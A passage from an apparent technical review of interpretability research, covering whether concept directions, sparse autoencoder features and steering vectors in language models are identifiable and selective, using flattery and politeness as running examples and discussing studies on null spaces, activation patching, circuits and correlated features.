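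The example also shows why the sizes of the changes have to vary. If politeness fell by exactly half as much as flattery rose whenever both changed, r would stay constant in those pairs. The average count for flattery and r would then be 4/3, the same as for the true concepts, so sparsity could no longer distinguish the two sets.

The guarantee covers only concepts that vary within pairs. Suppose flattery, politeness and formality have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only the first two vary within pairs. Adding the flattery direction changes the activation in the same way as raising formality and lowering politeness by equal amounts. The method identifies the flattery direction correctly, but the edit still has two interpretations once formality can vary.

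Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B, comparing its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) with those of four kinds of ordinary SAE and a supervised linear probe.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Ordinary SAEs | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.77 |
| Two concepts that may change together | 0.89 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.86 |
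| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.57–0.78 | 0.97 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.52–0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.90 |

The largest gain is for two correlated concepts in simple word pairs, where ordinary SAEs are most likely to merge features. The gains over the best ordinary SAE are only 0.01 on refusal and 0.02 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. The first is smaller than the variation between runs, and the second is only slightly larger. The probe does better on all four realistic data sets, and on sycophancy it matches the labels perfectly. Someone who already has labels for sycophancy would therefore have little reason to prefer the unsupervised method for finding it, although a probe that detects a concept well isn't necessarily a good steering vector.

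Higher MCC scores generally went with steering vectors closer to the actual difference in activations between texts that differed in one concept. A vector for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. Ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines on the household objects. In open-ended writing, the gender vector produced more female pronouns at low strengths than a vector from Google's published SAEs. The researchers used gender labels to choose that vector from the dictionary.

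The experiments differ from the theory in two ways. The proof measures sparsity by the number of nonzero entries, but training penalises their total size because the number is hard to optimise. The theory also assumes that the code has one entry per varying concept. Nobody knows how many concepts vary in ordinary text, so Joshi and colleagues made the code as long as the activation. In a separate check, codes with more entries than there were concepts had much lower MCC scores but steered more accurately, so a higher MCC does not always mean more accurate steering.

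The paper describes its evidence as preliminary and doesn't claim that its method always beats SAEs. The experiments left out large benchmarks, and the paper says the method needs testing on more complex data and harder tasks, especially before anyone relies on it for AI safety. The experiments used existing benchmarks with contrasting pairs, but the paper suggests that randomly paired texts from a data set would also do for training. Training on random pairs would probably be harder, because two unrelated texts differ in a great many concepts, and the second assumption fails if more concepts vary than the activation has dimensions.

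### Penalising overlap between features

Miller and colleagues change the model so that its features overlap less. They train the SAE with an extra loss term, the sum of the squared dot products between dictionary directions, weighted by a strength λ. They then freeze the dictionary, insert the SAE into the middle of the language model, and fine-tune the model around it, so that all information must pass through the nearly perpendicular features.

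They prove an upper bound on interference in a simplified linear model. Raising feature j by t changes the linear reading of feature k by t times the cosine between their directions. The gap between an edit's intended and actual effects therefore has a bound that shrinks as the average squared cosine falls. But that average can't reach zero when features outnumber dimensions. For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the squared changes in the readings of all other features add up to at least 15t² on average, however the directions are arranged. Each change is tiny, and a sparse encoder can filter out many of them, but the bound alone can't guarantee an isolated edit in a dictionary that large.

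Miller and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with school mathematics problems. In 3,960 cases, they replaced the feature for one male first name with the feature for another. The new name appeared in 74.9 percent of the answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2 percent with no penalty. Accuracy on the problems was about the same. The rest of the wording stayed slightly closer to the original, with an overlap score of 0.773 rather than 0.763. The two weaker penalties scored lower than no penalty, and Miller and colleagues treat those results as inconclusive.

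A person's name has no effect on the answer to a mathematics problem, but flattery and politeness are a harder case because they influence the same words. The test also doesn't show that the features are unique, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents uniqueness as a benefit of the method. Miller and colleagues themselves call the method only a possible route to better identifiability. The uniqueness argument above depends on the largest cosine between any two directions, and two concepts can stay close together even when the average overlap is small.

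### Concepts that separate behaviours

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look only for the concepts that explain a chosen behaviour. They sort prompts into classes by how the model responds, for example by how likely it is to refuse. A causal differentiating concept is one that must change for some prompt to move from one class to another, and changing it can be enough to move that prompt.

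Their proof assumes that the log-odds between the classes are linear in the concepts, and that for every concept, some pair of classes is separated by that concept alone. The first assumption gives affine identification, and the two together give elementwise identification. The reason is similar to the one for sparse shifts. Some prompts in the two classes differ in only one concept, and the learner searches for coordinates in which those prompts differ in only one entry. The learner finds these pairs itself, so nobody has to write matching prompts.

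In one test, the concepts were gender and income level in real biographies, and the researchers simulated the model's answers to whether each person earned a six-figure salary. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the method had an MCC of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for a version trained to rebuild its input and predict the class but not to find single-concept differences, and 0.51 for the two most predictive SAE features. The comparison with the SAEs favours the new method because they weren't trained to predict these classes. When the researchers used the concept labels to pick the best SAE feature for each concept, the SAE features' disentanglement score rose to as much as 0.76, still below the new method's 0.86. But the researchers had designed the simulated answers to satisfy their second assumption.

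Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to real refusals by Llama 3.1 8B, using harmful prompts, harmless prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful. The groups separated along two axes, which they interpreted as harmfulness and topic. They had no ground-truth concepts to check the axes against, and they leave steering with the axes to future work. Applying the method to flattery and politeness would require one pair of behaviour classes that differ only in flattery and another pair that differ only in politeness.

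## Can different internal edits have the same effect on behaviour?

Suppose the activation at some layer has only three coordinates. Flattery in the reply depends only on the first coordinate, politeness depends only on the second, and nothing depends on the third. Three possible edits then have these effects:

| Vector added | Change in flattery | Change in politeness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
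| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

An editor who measures only flattery can't tell these vectors apart. Choosing (1, 0, 1) instead of (1, 0, 0) does no harm, because the extra part has no effect on the reply. Choosing (1, 1, 0) makes the edit unselective because it also changes politeness, which the editor would discover by measuring politeness as well. If formality turned out to depend on the third coordinate, (1, 0, 1) would also do harm. A selective edit has to pass such tests for every behaviour on the editor's list at once.

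For any single behaviour, there are always many different edits with the same effect. To first order, a small edit changes a flattery score by the dot product of the added vector with the score's gradient. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the vectors that leave the score unchanged form a 4,095-dimensional space. Adding any small vector from that space to a working edit gives a different edit with the same first-order effect on the score. It is less obvious whether two different edits can have the same effect on everything the model writes.

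### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that they can. Let J be the matrix of sensitivities of the model's outputs to its activations, with one row for each token's score and one column for each coordinate. Adding αv to the activation changes the outputs by approximately αJv. The null space of J is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. For any such vector,

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

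so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. In the three-coordinate example, with flattery and politeness as the only outputs, the null space consists of the vectors (0, 0, t).

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion requires a null space that contains more than the zero vector. A typical model has about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 coordinates, so Jv₀ = 0 is a system of 50,000 equations in 4,000 unknowns, and zero may be the only solution. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and rely on the "effective" rank of J, which ignores directions whose sensitivity is below a small threshold, such as one ten-thousandth of the largest sensitivity. But a direction below the threshold still has a weak effect, and a strong enough push along it would change the text.

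Whether an exact null space exists depends on where the editor intervenes. At the final layer, none exists if the diversity condition from the theorem about next-word prediction holds, because the differences between token vectors then cover every dimension. Most editors instead add steering vectors to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for a null space there in GPT-2 Small, after layer 8, and found no direction that leaves every later component unaffected.

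An MLP layer, the part of the network that processes each token separately, unavoidably has an exact null space inside it. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them linearly to 768, so changes to those numbers along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything that follows.

J depends on the prompt, so a vector has no effect on behaviour in general only if it lies in the null space for every prompt. A vector that has no effect on an answer about tax law might change a poem. Venkatesh and Kurapath show that testing more prompts doesn't remove the ambiguity if the prompts' null spaces share directions. Otherwise, each new prompt rules out more of the alternative vectors.

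Strong edits can break the equivalence too. Suppose formality equals the square of the third coordinate, and that coordinate is currently zero. Formality's sensitivity to the coordinate is then zero, so (0, 0, 1) is in the null space, but adding twice that vector raises formality by 4.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space by looking for directions in which activations vary little. But a direction can have low variance without being in the null space, because a coordinate might be the same for every prompt and still have a large effect when someone changes it.

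They also list four assumptions that would make steering vectors identifiable. Three are familiar: independent concepts, sparsity and data from several settings. The fourth, consistency across layers, requires the vector at one layer to turn into the vector at the next. They expect this to filter out null-space directions, but it can't remove a direction that has exactly zero first-order effect on the outputs. By the chain rule, the change that direction causes at the next layer also has no first-order effect on them.

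### The tests with random directions

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, with traits including formality, politeness and humour. They built a steering vector for each trait from contrasting prompts, such as requests for a formal and a casual message about technology. They then altered each vector by adding a random direction perpendicular to it. With both the original and altered vectors, they generated ten replies to each of 100 new prompts and scored the replies from 0 to 1 for the trait.

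The two versions had similar average scores. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, averaged 0.080 for Qwen and 0.100 for Llama over ten random directions per trait. By convention, a value of 0.2 counts as a small difference.

We would expect this result even if there were no null space. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the direction that most increases formality, so adding it should hardly change the formality score, though it might change many other things about the reply. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that only 20 to 25 percent of a random perturbation lies in the null space.

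The perturbations may also have been small. The procedure keeps the new vector about as long as the original, but adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length. If the length can grow by at most 5 percent, the added vector can be at most about a third as long as the original, and the cosine between the original and new vectors is at least 0.95.

Venkatesh and Kurapath expected equivalent vectors to produce highly correlated scores as well as similar averages. The correlations were between 0.02 and 0.41. Random variation in the generated text could explain such low values, but so could real differences between the vectors' effects on individual prompts. Such differences would mean the vectors aren't equivalent under Venkatesh and Kurapath's definition, which requires the same outputs on every prompt.

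Steering with the random direction alone was 96 to 101 percent as effective as steering with the extracted vector. A null space can't explain this, because a vector from the null space should have no effect by itself. If the percentages compare raw scores, both vectors may have left the replies about as formal or funny as they were before. If they compare changes in the scores, random directions raised each trait about as much as the vector extracted for it. Either way, the extracted vectors seem to have had little effect specific to their traits.

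Similar scores are evidence of equivalent edits only if the original edit clearly works. In a further test of formality at strengths from 0 to 2, the two vectors' scores differed by at most 0.023, which Venkatesh and Kurapath describe as a deviation of less than 2.5 percent. These figures imply scores of around 0.9 out of 1, so formality may have had little room to increase.

Vectors from two extraction methods had cosines from −0.54 to +0.32. If both vectors in a pair clearly changed the same trait, such different directions would be much better evidence of non-uniqueness than small random perturbations. Someone editing the model would still have to find out what else each vector changed.

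### Edits that use a dormant pathway

A direction can have a large and reliable effect on behaviour even if the network doesn't normally use it. Makelov and colleagues show this with activation patching, which means running a model on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another. If the output changes to match the second input, the replaced part seems to contain the relevant information. Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

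Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore comes entirely from the third unit. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Running the network on x = 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1), and running it on x = 5 gives (5, 0, 5). We then patch the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the second run into the first. The runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5, although the patch doesn't change the third unit. The patch uses the first unit's information about the input to activate the second unit, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

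They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people. A typical one mentions Mary and John, then mentions John again as he hands over some milk, and stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". To predict this name, the model represents whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search, which learns which direction to patch by optimising the effect on the output. They applied it to the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and separately to the residual stream after that layer.

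The table gives the reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. At 100 percent the preference disappears, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What the researchers patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

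Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that can't influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right answer. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, the researchers could still find a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. The residual stream direction didn't depend on a disconnected part in this way. No direction there is disconnected from everything, so the researchers tested this by removing the part that has no effect on the three attention heads most responsible for the task.

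In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, object to calling these directions illusions. They regard the directions as ordinary in networks that spread information over many units. They also show that the direction everyone accepts in the tiny network, (0, 0, 1), fails the test for illusions. Patching this direction from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 5. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the patch then gives only 1.8.

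That calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the illusory direction also gives 5 when treated the same way. The objection therefore still holds in a different form, because the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, while they routinely find much higher rates in their own studies, such as about 85 percent for the Alpaca model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to a prediction, so a shift of almost half from one component is substantial even if it rarely changes the answer.

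Both groups accept that patching these directions changes the output. They disagree about whether a successful patch reveals how the model normally represents something. An editor may not need to know that, but a patch's side effects still depend on the pathway it uses. No input to the tiny network produces the hidden values (3, 2, 1). If these units were part of a larger network, a patch that set them to those values would give the other parts a combination that never occurred in training, and the editor couldn't predict their response from how they behave in normal use.

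The risk is probably greater for directions learned by optimisation than for steering vectors made from average activations. In the tiny network, the difference between the average activations for large and small inputs always points along (1, 0, 1). This direction includes the useless first unit but not the dormant second one, which never varies. The risk also applies to weight edits, because Makelov and colleagues show that ROME's fact edits closely resemble patches along one direction. Such an edit can work through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which may help explain why locating a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it.

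### Several circuits in one network

Someone editing a network might try to avoid these problems by working out how it produces a behaviour and changing only the responsible parts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests whether there is only one explanation of how a network produces a behaviour, using networks small enough to check nearly every possible explanation. The main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

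The researchers tried removing every possible combination of units and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's variables should. They found 159 perfect matches in total, with at least one for each algorithm.

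The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline stopped after four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

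These counts come from toy networks, and the researchers accept that language models may differ. The XOR network has so few units that many of its circuits must overlap heavily. But even two perfect circuits can lead to different edits. If each can produce a behaviour without the other, disabling one may leave the behaviour unchanged. If both also contribute to other behaviours, the side effects depend on which one the editor changes.

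The paper also describes a pragmatic view on which an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it helps people predict and control the network. By that standard, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) are equally good. But a test of control that measured only flattery would also accept (1, 1, 0).

### Edits that supply the behaviour themselves

The searches above allowed only simple relations between a network and its explanation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine what happens without that limit. They study causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. An alignment map determines which changes correspond. The researcher uses the map to translate an activation into new coordinates, replaces the coordinates assigned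 to one variable, and uses the inverse map to turn the result back into an activation.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm fits every network that solves the task, under fairly weak conditions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
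4. The network has enough room to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The second condition means that a complicated enough map can recover the whole input from the activation. The third means that the map can then produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map therefore performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

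In practice, the map can do this even for an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters sentences like the one about Mary and John, and compared the models with a simple algorithm that tracks the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, interventions on untrained models matched the algorithm's answers 100 percent of the time, although the models couldn't do the task. With a linear map, the match improved during training roughly as the model's own performance did, and was nearly perfect only for the fully trained model.

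Nonlinear maps can also remove differences between layers that look informative. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, but nonlinear maps worked almost equally well in all layers. The linear results alone would suggest that the third layer is a bad place to edit.

However, the learned nonlinear map for the name task performed poorly when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. Testing an edit on new material can therefore reveal that a map has partly memorised its examples. A steering vector has much less capacity to memorise examples, because it adds the same numbers to every activation. This is a practical reason to prefer simple edits even if some concepts are nonlinear, although Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

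### Comparison with a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes statistical checks for results of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for patterns that would appear by chance.

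The paper reports a similar result for an untrained BERT model with random weights. A probe trained on the model's activations for 300 film-review sentences could predict to some extent whether a sentence was positive. The untrained model can't have learned anything about sentiment, but its activations still carry some information about the words in each sentence, which a probe can use.

The basic remedy is to apply the same method to a randomised copy of the network and report how much better the result is for the trained one. Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network, rotate its representations at random, or use a partly trained version. Each comparison rules out a different trivial explanation. In the paper's test on probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared when compared with random networks, and many of the remaining effects became much smaller.

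An editor can test steering in the same way, by comparing a flattery vector with random vectors of the same length and with no steering. The extracted vectors in Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiment would fail this test, because random directions alone scored almost the same. The MLP direction in GPT-2 would also seem less informative beside the stronger direction that Makelov and colleagues found with random weights.

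*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats such checks as a minimal requirement, because more than one explanation can do better than chance. Sometimes the evidence is too limited to choose between explanations, and restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can help. In other cases the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, and researchers need more targeted interventions to find them. In the three-coordinate example, both (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) would change flattery far more than a random vector would, and only measuring politeness would distinguish them.

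## Do features that look separate act separately?

People with long feet are usually tall, an example that *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses to explain why correlated factors are hard to separate. We can imagine feet growing while height stays the same, but a model trained on pictures of people might combine the two into a single "size" factor. Flattery and politeness may be related in a similar way. If they always rose and fell together in a collection of texts, no method could separate them from those texts without further assumptions. Separation is possible in principle when one sometimes changes without the other, but common methods may still fail.

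### Concepts that usually change together

A method that looks for independent coordinates can choose the wrong ones when the true concepts are correlated. Let flattery and politeness follow normal distributions with variance 1, as before, but with a correlation of 0.8. Their scaled sum u then has a variance of 1.8 and their scaled difference v a variance of 0.2. The covariance of u and v is still zero, which for jointly normal variables means that they are independent. The method therefore chooses u and v over flattery and politeness, whereas it could not distinguish between the two pairs when the true concepts were independent.

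Träuble and colleagues prove a more general version for models that assume independent latent variables, as most variational autoencoders do. Under their conditions, every such model that fits the data perfectly is entangled. For example, a model with separate coordinates for foot length and height would generate tall people with tiny feet too often, so it would fit the data worse than a model that blends the two.

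They then trained 2,880 models, using the same six methods as Locatello and colleagues, on images in which two factors were correlated to varying degrees. In one set of images, the two factors were an object's size and the viewing angle. When the correlation was strong, one coordinate typically followed the line along which both factors rose together, and another moved across it, much like u and v. On a score of how hard two factors are to separate, the correlated pair averaged 0.38, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. With a weak correlation it averaged 0.13. The effect was much smaller in two other sets of images, at 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16. Standard disentanglement scores didn't reveal the problem because they average over all factors.

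A little extra supervision largely fixed the models. A linear regression on the two blended coordinates, fitted with labels for 100 images, reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often produced perfect disentanglement, even though the correlation was also present in the pairs.

### Every combination, however rare

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) proposes requiring concepts to have independent support rather than to be independent. Independent support means that every combination of the concepts' possible values can occur, however rarely, so correlated concepts can meet the requirement. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues arrived at the same idea separately in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022). Their example is that cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is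 still possible.

Suppose flattery and politeness each range from −1 to 1, and most texts score about the same on both. A few texts are polite without flattery, and a few are flattering but rude ("You're a genius, so stop wasting my time"). As in the earlier example where the texts filled a square, the blends u and v can each reach 1.41 but never in the same text. The requirement therefore rules out the blends, even though flattery and politeness are strongly correlated. It wouldn't rule them out if the concepts were normally distributed, because normal distributions have no limits, so every combination of u and v could occur too.

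Roth and colleagues turned the requirement into a training penalty. For each pair of coordinates, their method combines every value of one with every value of the other across a batch of images, then finds the combination furthest from any real image's coordinates. The penalty grows with that distance. They check only pairs because no realistic data set contains every combination of many factors.

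On images of coloured 3D shapes, adding the penalty to a standard method raised the median disentanglement score from 70.7 to 91.2 out of 100 when the factors were uncorrelated. When one factor was correlated with all the others, the score rose from 38.0 to 63.5. The penalty didn't fully make up for the correlation, probably because some combinations of factors hardly ever appeared in the training data. On two other sets of images, no method scored above 25 when the factors were correlated in this way.

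### Blends in sparse autoencoders

*Feature Hedging* (2025) explains why small SAE dictionaries merge correlated features. It analyses a one-entry dictionary trained on data with two true features, where the second occurs only with the first. For example, suppose politeness and flattery have perpendicular directions p and f, each of length 1. Half the texts are only polite, and the other half are polite and flattering. An entry along p misses all the flattery, which gives an average squared error of 0.50. The best entry points along p + 0.62f, which gets both kinds of text slightly wrong but reduces the error to 0.19. An editor who used this entry to make a reply more polite would also make it more flattering. In the paper's toy models, dictionaries with enough entries learned the true features despite the correlation.

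An autoencoder can also mix correlated features if its sparsity setting allows too few active entries. In a toy model with five features, of which two were active on average, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) limited the autoencoder to an average of 1.8 active entries. The entries for four of the features then included part of the fifth if those features were positively correlated with it, and a negative amount of it if they were negatively correlated. When the features were uncorrelated, the entries didn't mix them.

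### Four known concepts in a language model

Mueller and colleagues tested how well correlated concepts in language models can be detected and steered. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with known values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set had 1,007. The researchers could set the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain anywhere from 0 to 1 by repeating sentences that had both.

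They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M, an open model with only 70 million parameters, and Gemma 2 2B. They used the activations to train several kinds of SAE, including the sparse shift autoencoder, and linear probes, which also used the labels. The language models stayed frozen, so the correlation could affect only what the SAEs and probes learned.

Their first measure was the mean correlation coefficient. For each concept value, they chose the feature that correlated best with it in the training data and then measured its correlation on the test sentences, where the concepts were uncorrelated. The lack of correlation matters because, as Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, the score can approach 1 for blended representations when the concepts are highly correlated. The blend u, for example, has a correlation of 0.71 with flattery when flattery and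 politeness are independent, but 0.97 when those two have a correlation of 0.9. Joshi and colleagues also show that searching through many features in a small sample finds high correlations by chance. Choosing features on one set of sentences and scoring them on another avoids these chance results.

Probes scored best until the correlation reached 0.9, so they are the best choice for someone who already has labels. Scores for the probes and for SpADE, a flexible kind of SAE, held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then fell. Sparse shift autoencoders kept their scores even at a correlation of 1. Mueller and colleagues say the theory behind these autoencoders predicts this result. But the theorem requires each concept to change in some pairs where the other stays fixed, and no such pairs exist for science and positive sentiment at a correlation of 1. The grammar might also explain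 the result, because phrases such as "with remarkable success" express sentiment alone and appear in only some of the positive sentences, so a feature could represent the phrase separately from the topic.

Two finer scores show how the features divide up the concepts. Both start from the importance of each feature for predicting each concept:

disentanglement = 1 − entropy of a feature's importance across concepts,

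completeness = 1 − entropy of a concept's importance across features.

Here entropy runs from 0, when all the importance is in one place, to 1, when it is spread evenly. With four concepts, a feature that matters only for tense has a disentanglement of 1, one that matters equally for tense and voice and not for the other two has 0.5, and one that matters equally for all four has 0.

The SAEs had high disentanglement, meaning that most features tracked a single concept, but low completeness, meaning that each concept was spread over many features. Probes generally needed about ten features to get close to their best performance. The high disentanglement may be partly an artefact of dictionary size, because Joshi and colleagues found that the score for a blended representation rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates per concept rose from 1.5 to 10. But the original activations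 also have far more coordinates than there are concepts, and they scored lower than the SAEs, so dictionary size can't be the whole explanation.

### Steering one feature at a time

If most features track a single concept, we might expect changing a feature to change only that concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature most correlated with a concept value, set it to a multiple of its largest value in the training data, and decoded the result. They measured the effect on every concept with a second set of probes at the final layer. On ordinary sentences, each of these probes was accurate for its own concept and no better than chance for the others.

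The researchers then calculated the selectivity of each feature. If steering feature i changes the log-probability of its target value zᵢ by Δᵢ log p(zᵢ), then

selectivity = |Δᵢ log p(zᵢ)| / Σⱼ |Δᵢ log p(zⱼ)|,

where the sum runs over all the values of the other concepts. For a feature that targets science, it includes past tense and positive sentiment but not fantasy, since making a text more scientific should make it less like fantasy. A companion score, steering independence, divides the same numerator by the changes that the other concepts' features cause in zᵢ. It is high when only one feature affects the concept.

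A selectivity of 1 means that the target changed as much as all the other values combined. There are seven to nine other values, so at a selectivity of 0.3 each changes, on average, by roughly 40 percent as much as the target. In the revised version of the paper, the averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so even at the highest average the other values together changed more than the target did. Top-K SAEs averaged between 0.45 and 0.84.

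The first version of the paper reported lower figures. Eleven of its twelve averages were between 0.25 and 0.33, although the best single feature in each condition scored between 0.61 and 2.74. That version chose features by their estimated influence on a probe at the final layer instead of by correlation. The revised paper compared both methods, and features chosen for influence had much larger effects but were slightly less selective. Someone editing a model may therefore have to give up some selectivity to get a stronger effect.

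In the first version, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference to the overall pattern of cross-effects, so correlation in the SAE's training data can't be the main cause. Later layers may spread the effect of a clean middle-layer feature to other concepts, but that can't explain the cross-effects of features from the sparse shift autoencoders, which worked on the final layer, where the probes also were. At least some of those features must have pointed partly along the directions that the probes used for other concepts.

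*SwordBench* (2026) found a similar gap between detection and control in vision models. How accurately a direction classified a concept did not reliably predict the side effects of steering with it, and neither did measurements of the direction itself.

### Additive effects without selectivity

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once to test whether the edits were disjoint. They predicted the joint effect by adding the changes in log-odds from the two separate edits, then compared this prediction with the actual change. The fit was almost perfect. R², which is 1 when the prediction explains all the variation, ranged from 0.98 to 1.00 in the revised version of the paper. The lowest value in the first version was 0.93.

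Such edits can still change concepts other than the target, as in the earlier example with flattery and formality. In the invented case below, feature A best matches science and feature B best matches positive sentiment. The table shows the change in log-odds.

| Edit | Science | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +2 |
| A and B together | +4 | +3 |
| 0.4 × A and −0.2 × B | +1 | 0 |

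The third row is the sum of the first two, so R² would be 1, even though A also makes the text more positive and B also makes it more scientific. Conversely, two edits might each leave formality unchanged when used alone but raise it when used together, perhaps because upbeat scientific prose starts to resemble a press release. The pair would then not be disjoint, even though each edit is selective with respect to formality.

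Mueller and colleagues describe additive features as operating in separate spaces, but additivity alone doesn't show this. Suppose steering adds the vectors a and b to a middle layer, and the rest of the network responds linearly, through a matrix J. A linear probe w at the final layer then registers

w·J(a + b) = w·Ja + w·Jb.

This holds for any two vectors, even identical ones. A high R² therefore mainly shows that the later layers responded almost linearly to the edits. The sparse shift autoencoders have no layers between the edit and the probe, so arithmetic guarantees perfect additivity. It isn't guaranteed for edits to a middle layer, and some ReLU SAEs, the standard type, departed from it slightly.

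Additivity is still useful because an editor can combine such edits into a selective one, as with u and v. In the last row of the table, increasing A slightly raises science by 1.2 and positive sentiment by 0.4, and decreasing B slightly cancels the extra sentiment and 0.2 of the science. This requires the effects to scale with the strength of the edit and stay similar across texts. The editor also needs to measure every concept that should stay fixed and to have enough features with different patterns of effects to cancel all the unwanted changes.

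### How far the result reaches

Mueller and colleagues steered one feature per concept, although they found that a concept is usually spread over about ten. Their selectivity figures therefore apply to single-feature steering, a common way of using SAEs, and steering a combination of features might be more selective. In the first version, they also set each feature to five times its highest normal value, which may have pushed the activations well outside the range later layers usually handle.

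Because the experiment used only four concepts and a known grammar, the researchers had a correct label for every sentence and could make the concepts uncorrelated in the test set, which nobody can do with ordinary text. There were still cross-effects between tense and sentiment, which suggests that concepts as closely related as flattery and politeness will be at least as hard to separate. But the sentences are simple and artificial, both models are small, and none of the concepts varies continuously the way flattery does.

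*Stories in Space* (2026) examined concepts in stories and found that, for emotions and for genres, the distances between concepts partly predicted how much steering one would shift another. The distances didn't predict this for an arbitrary collection of concepts, though some of those were still related. For example, animals and magic tended to occur together because many of the animals could talk.

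Probes also don't measure the text a model writes, so Mueller and colleagues give a few examples of generated text as a check. When they turned up a science feature, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a girl with a congenital heart disease. With an SAE trained on the fully correlated data, the story was again about a girl with a heart condition, but it also described her as "brave". They report that such SAEs tended to change several concepts at once.

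Two later studies combined steering vectors for different attributes, which earlier work had done with results ranging from mild success to destructive interference. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that adding vectors for attributes such as output language and conciseness works reliably if each is applied at the right layer and strength. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) instead trained gates that adjust the vectors to the context and to each other, and concluded that the vectors combine well when the method accounts for their interactions. The need for such adjustments suggests that effects on whole replies add up less neatly than the probe readings in Mueller and colleagues' experiment.

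## How much does steering one behaviour change others?

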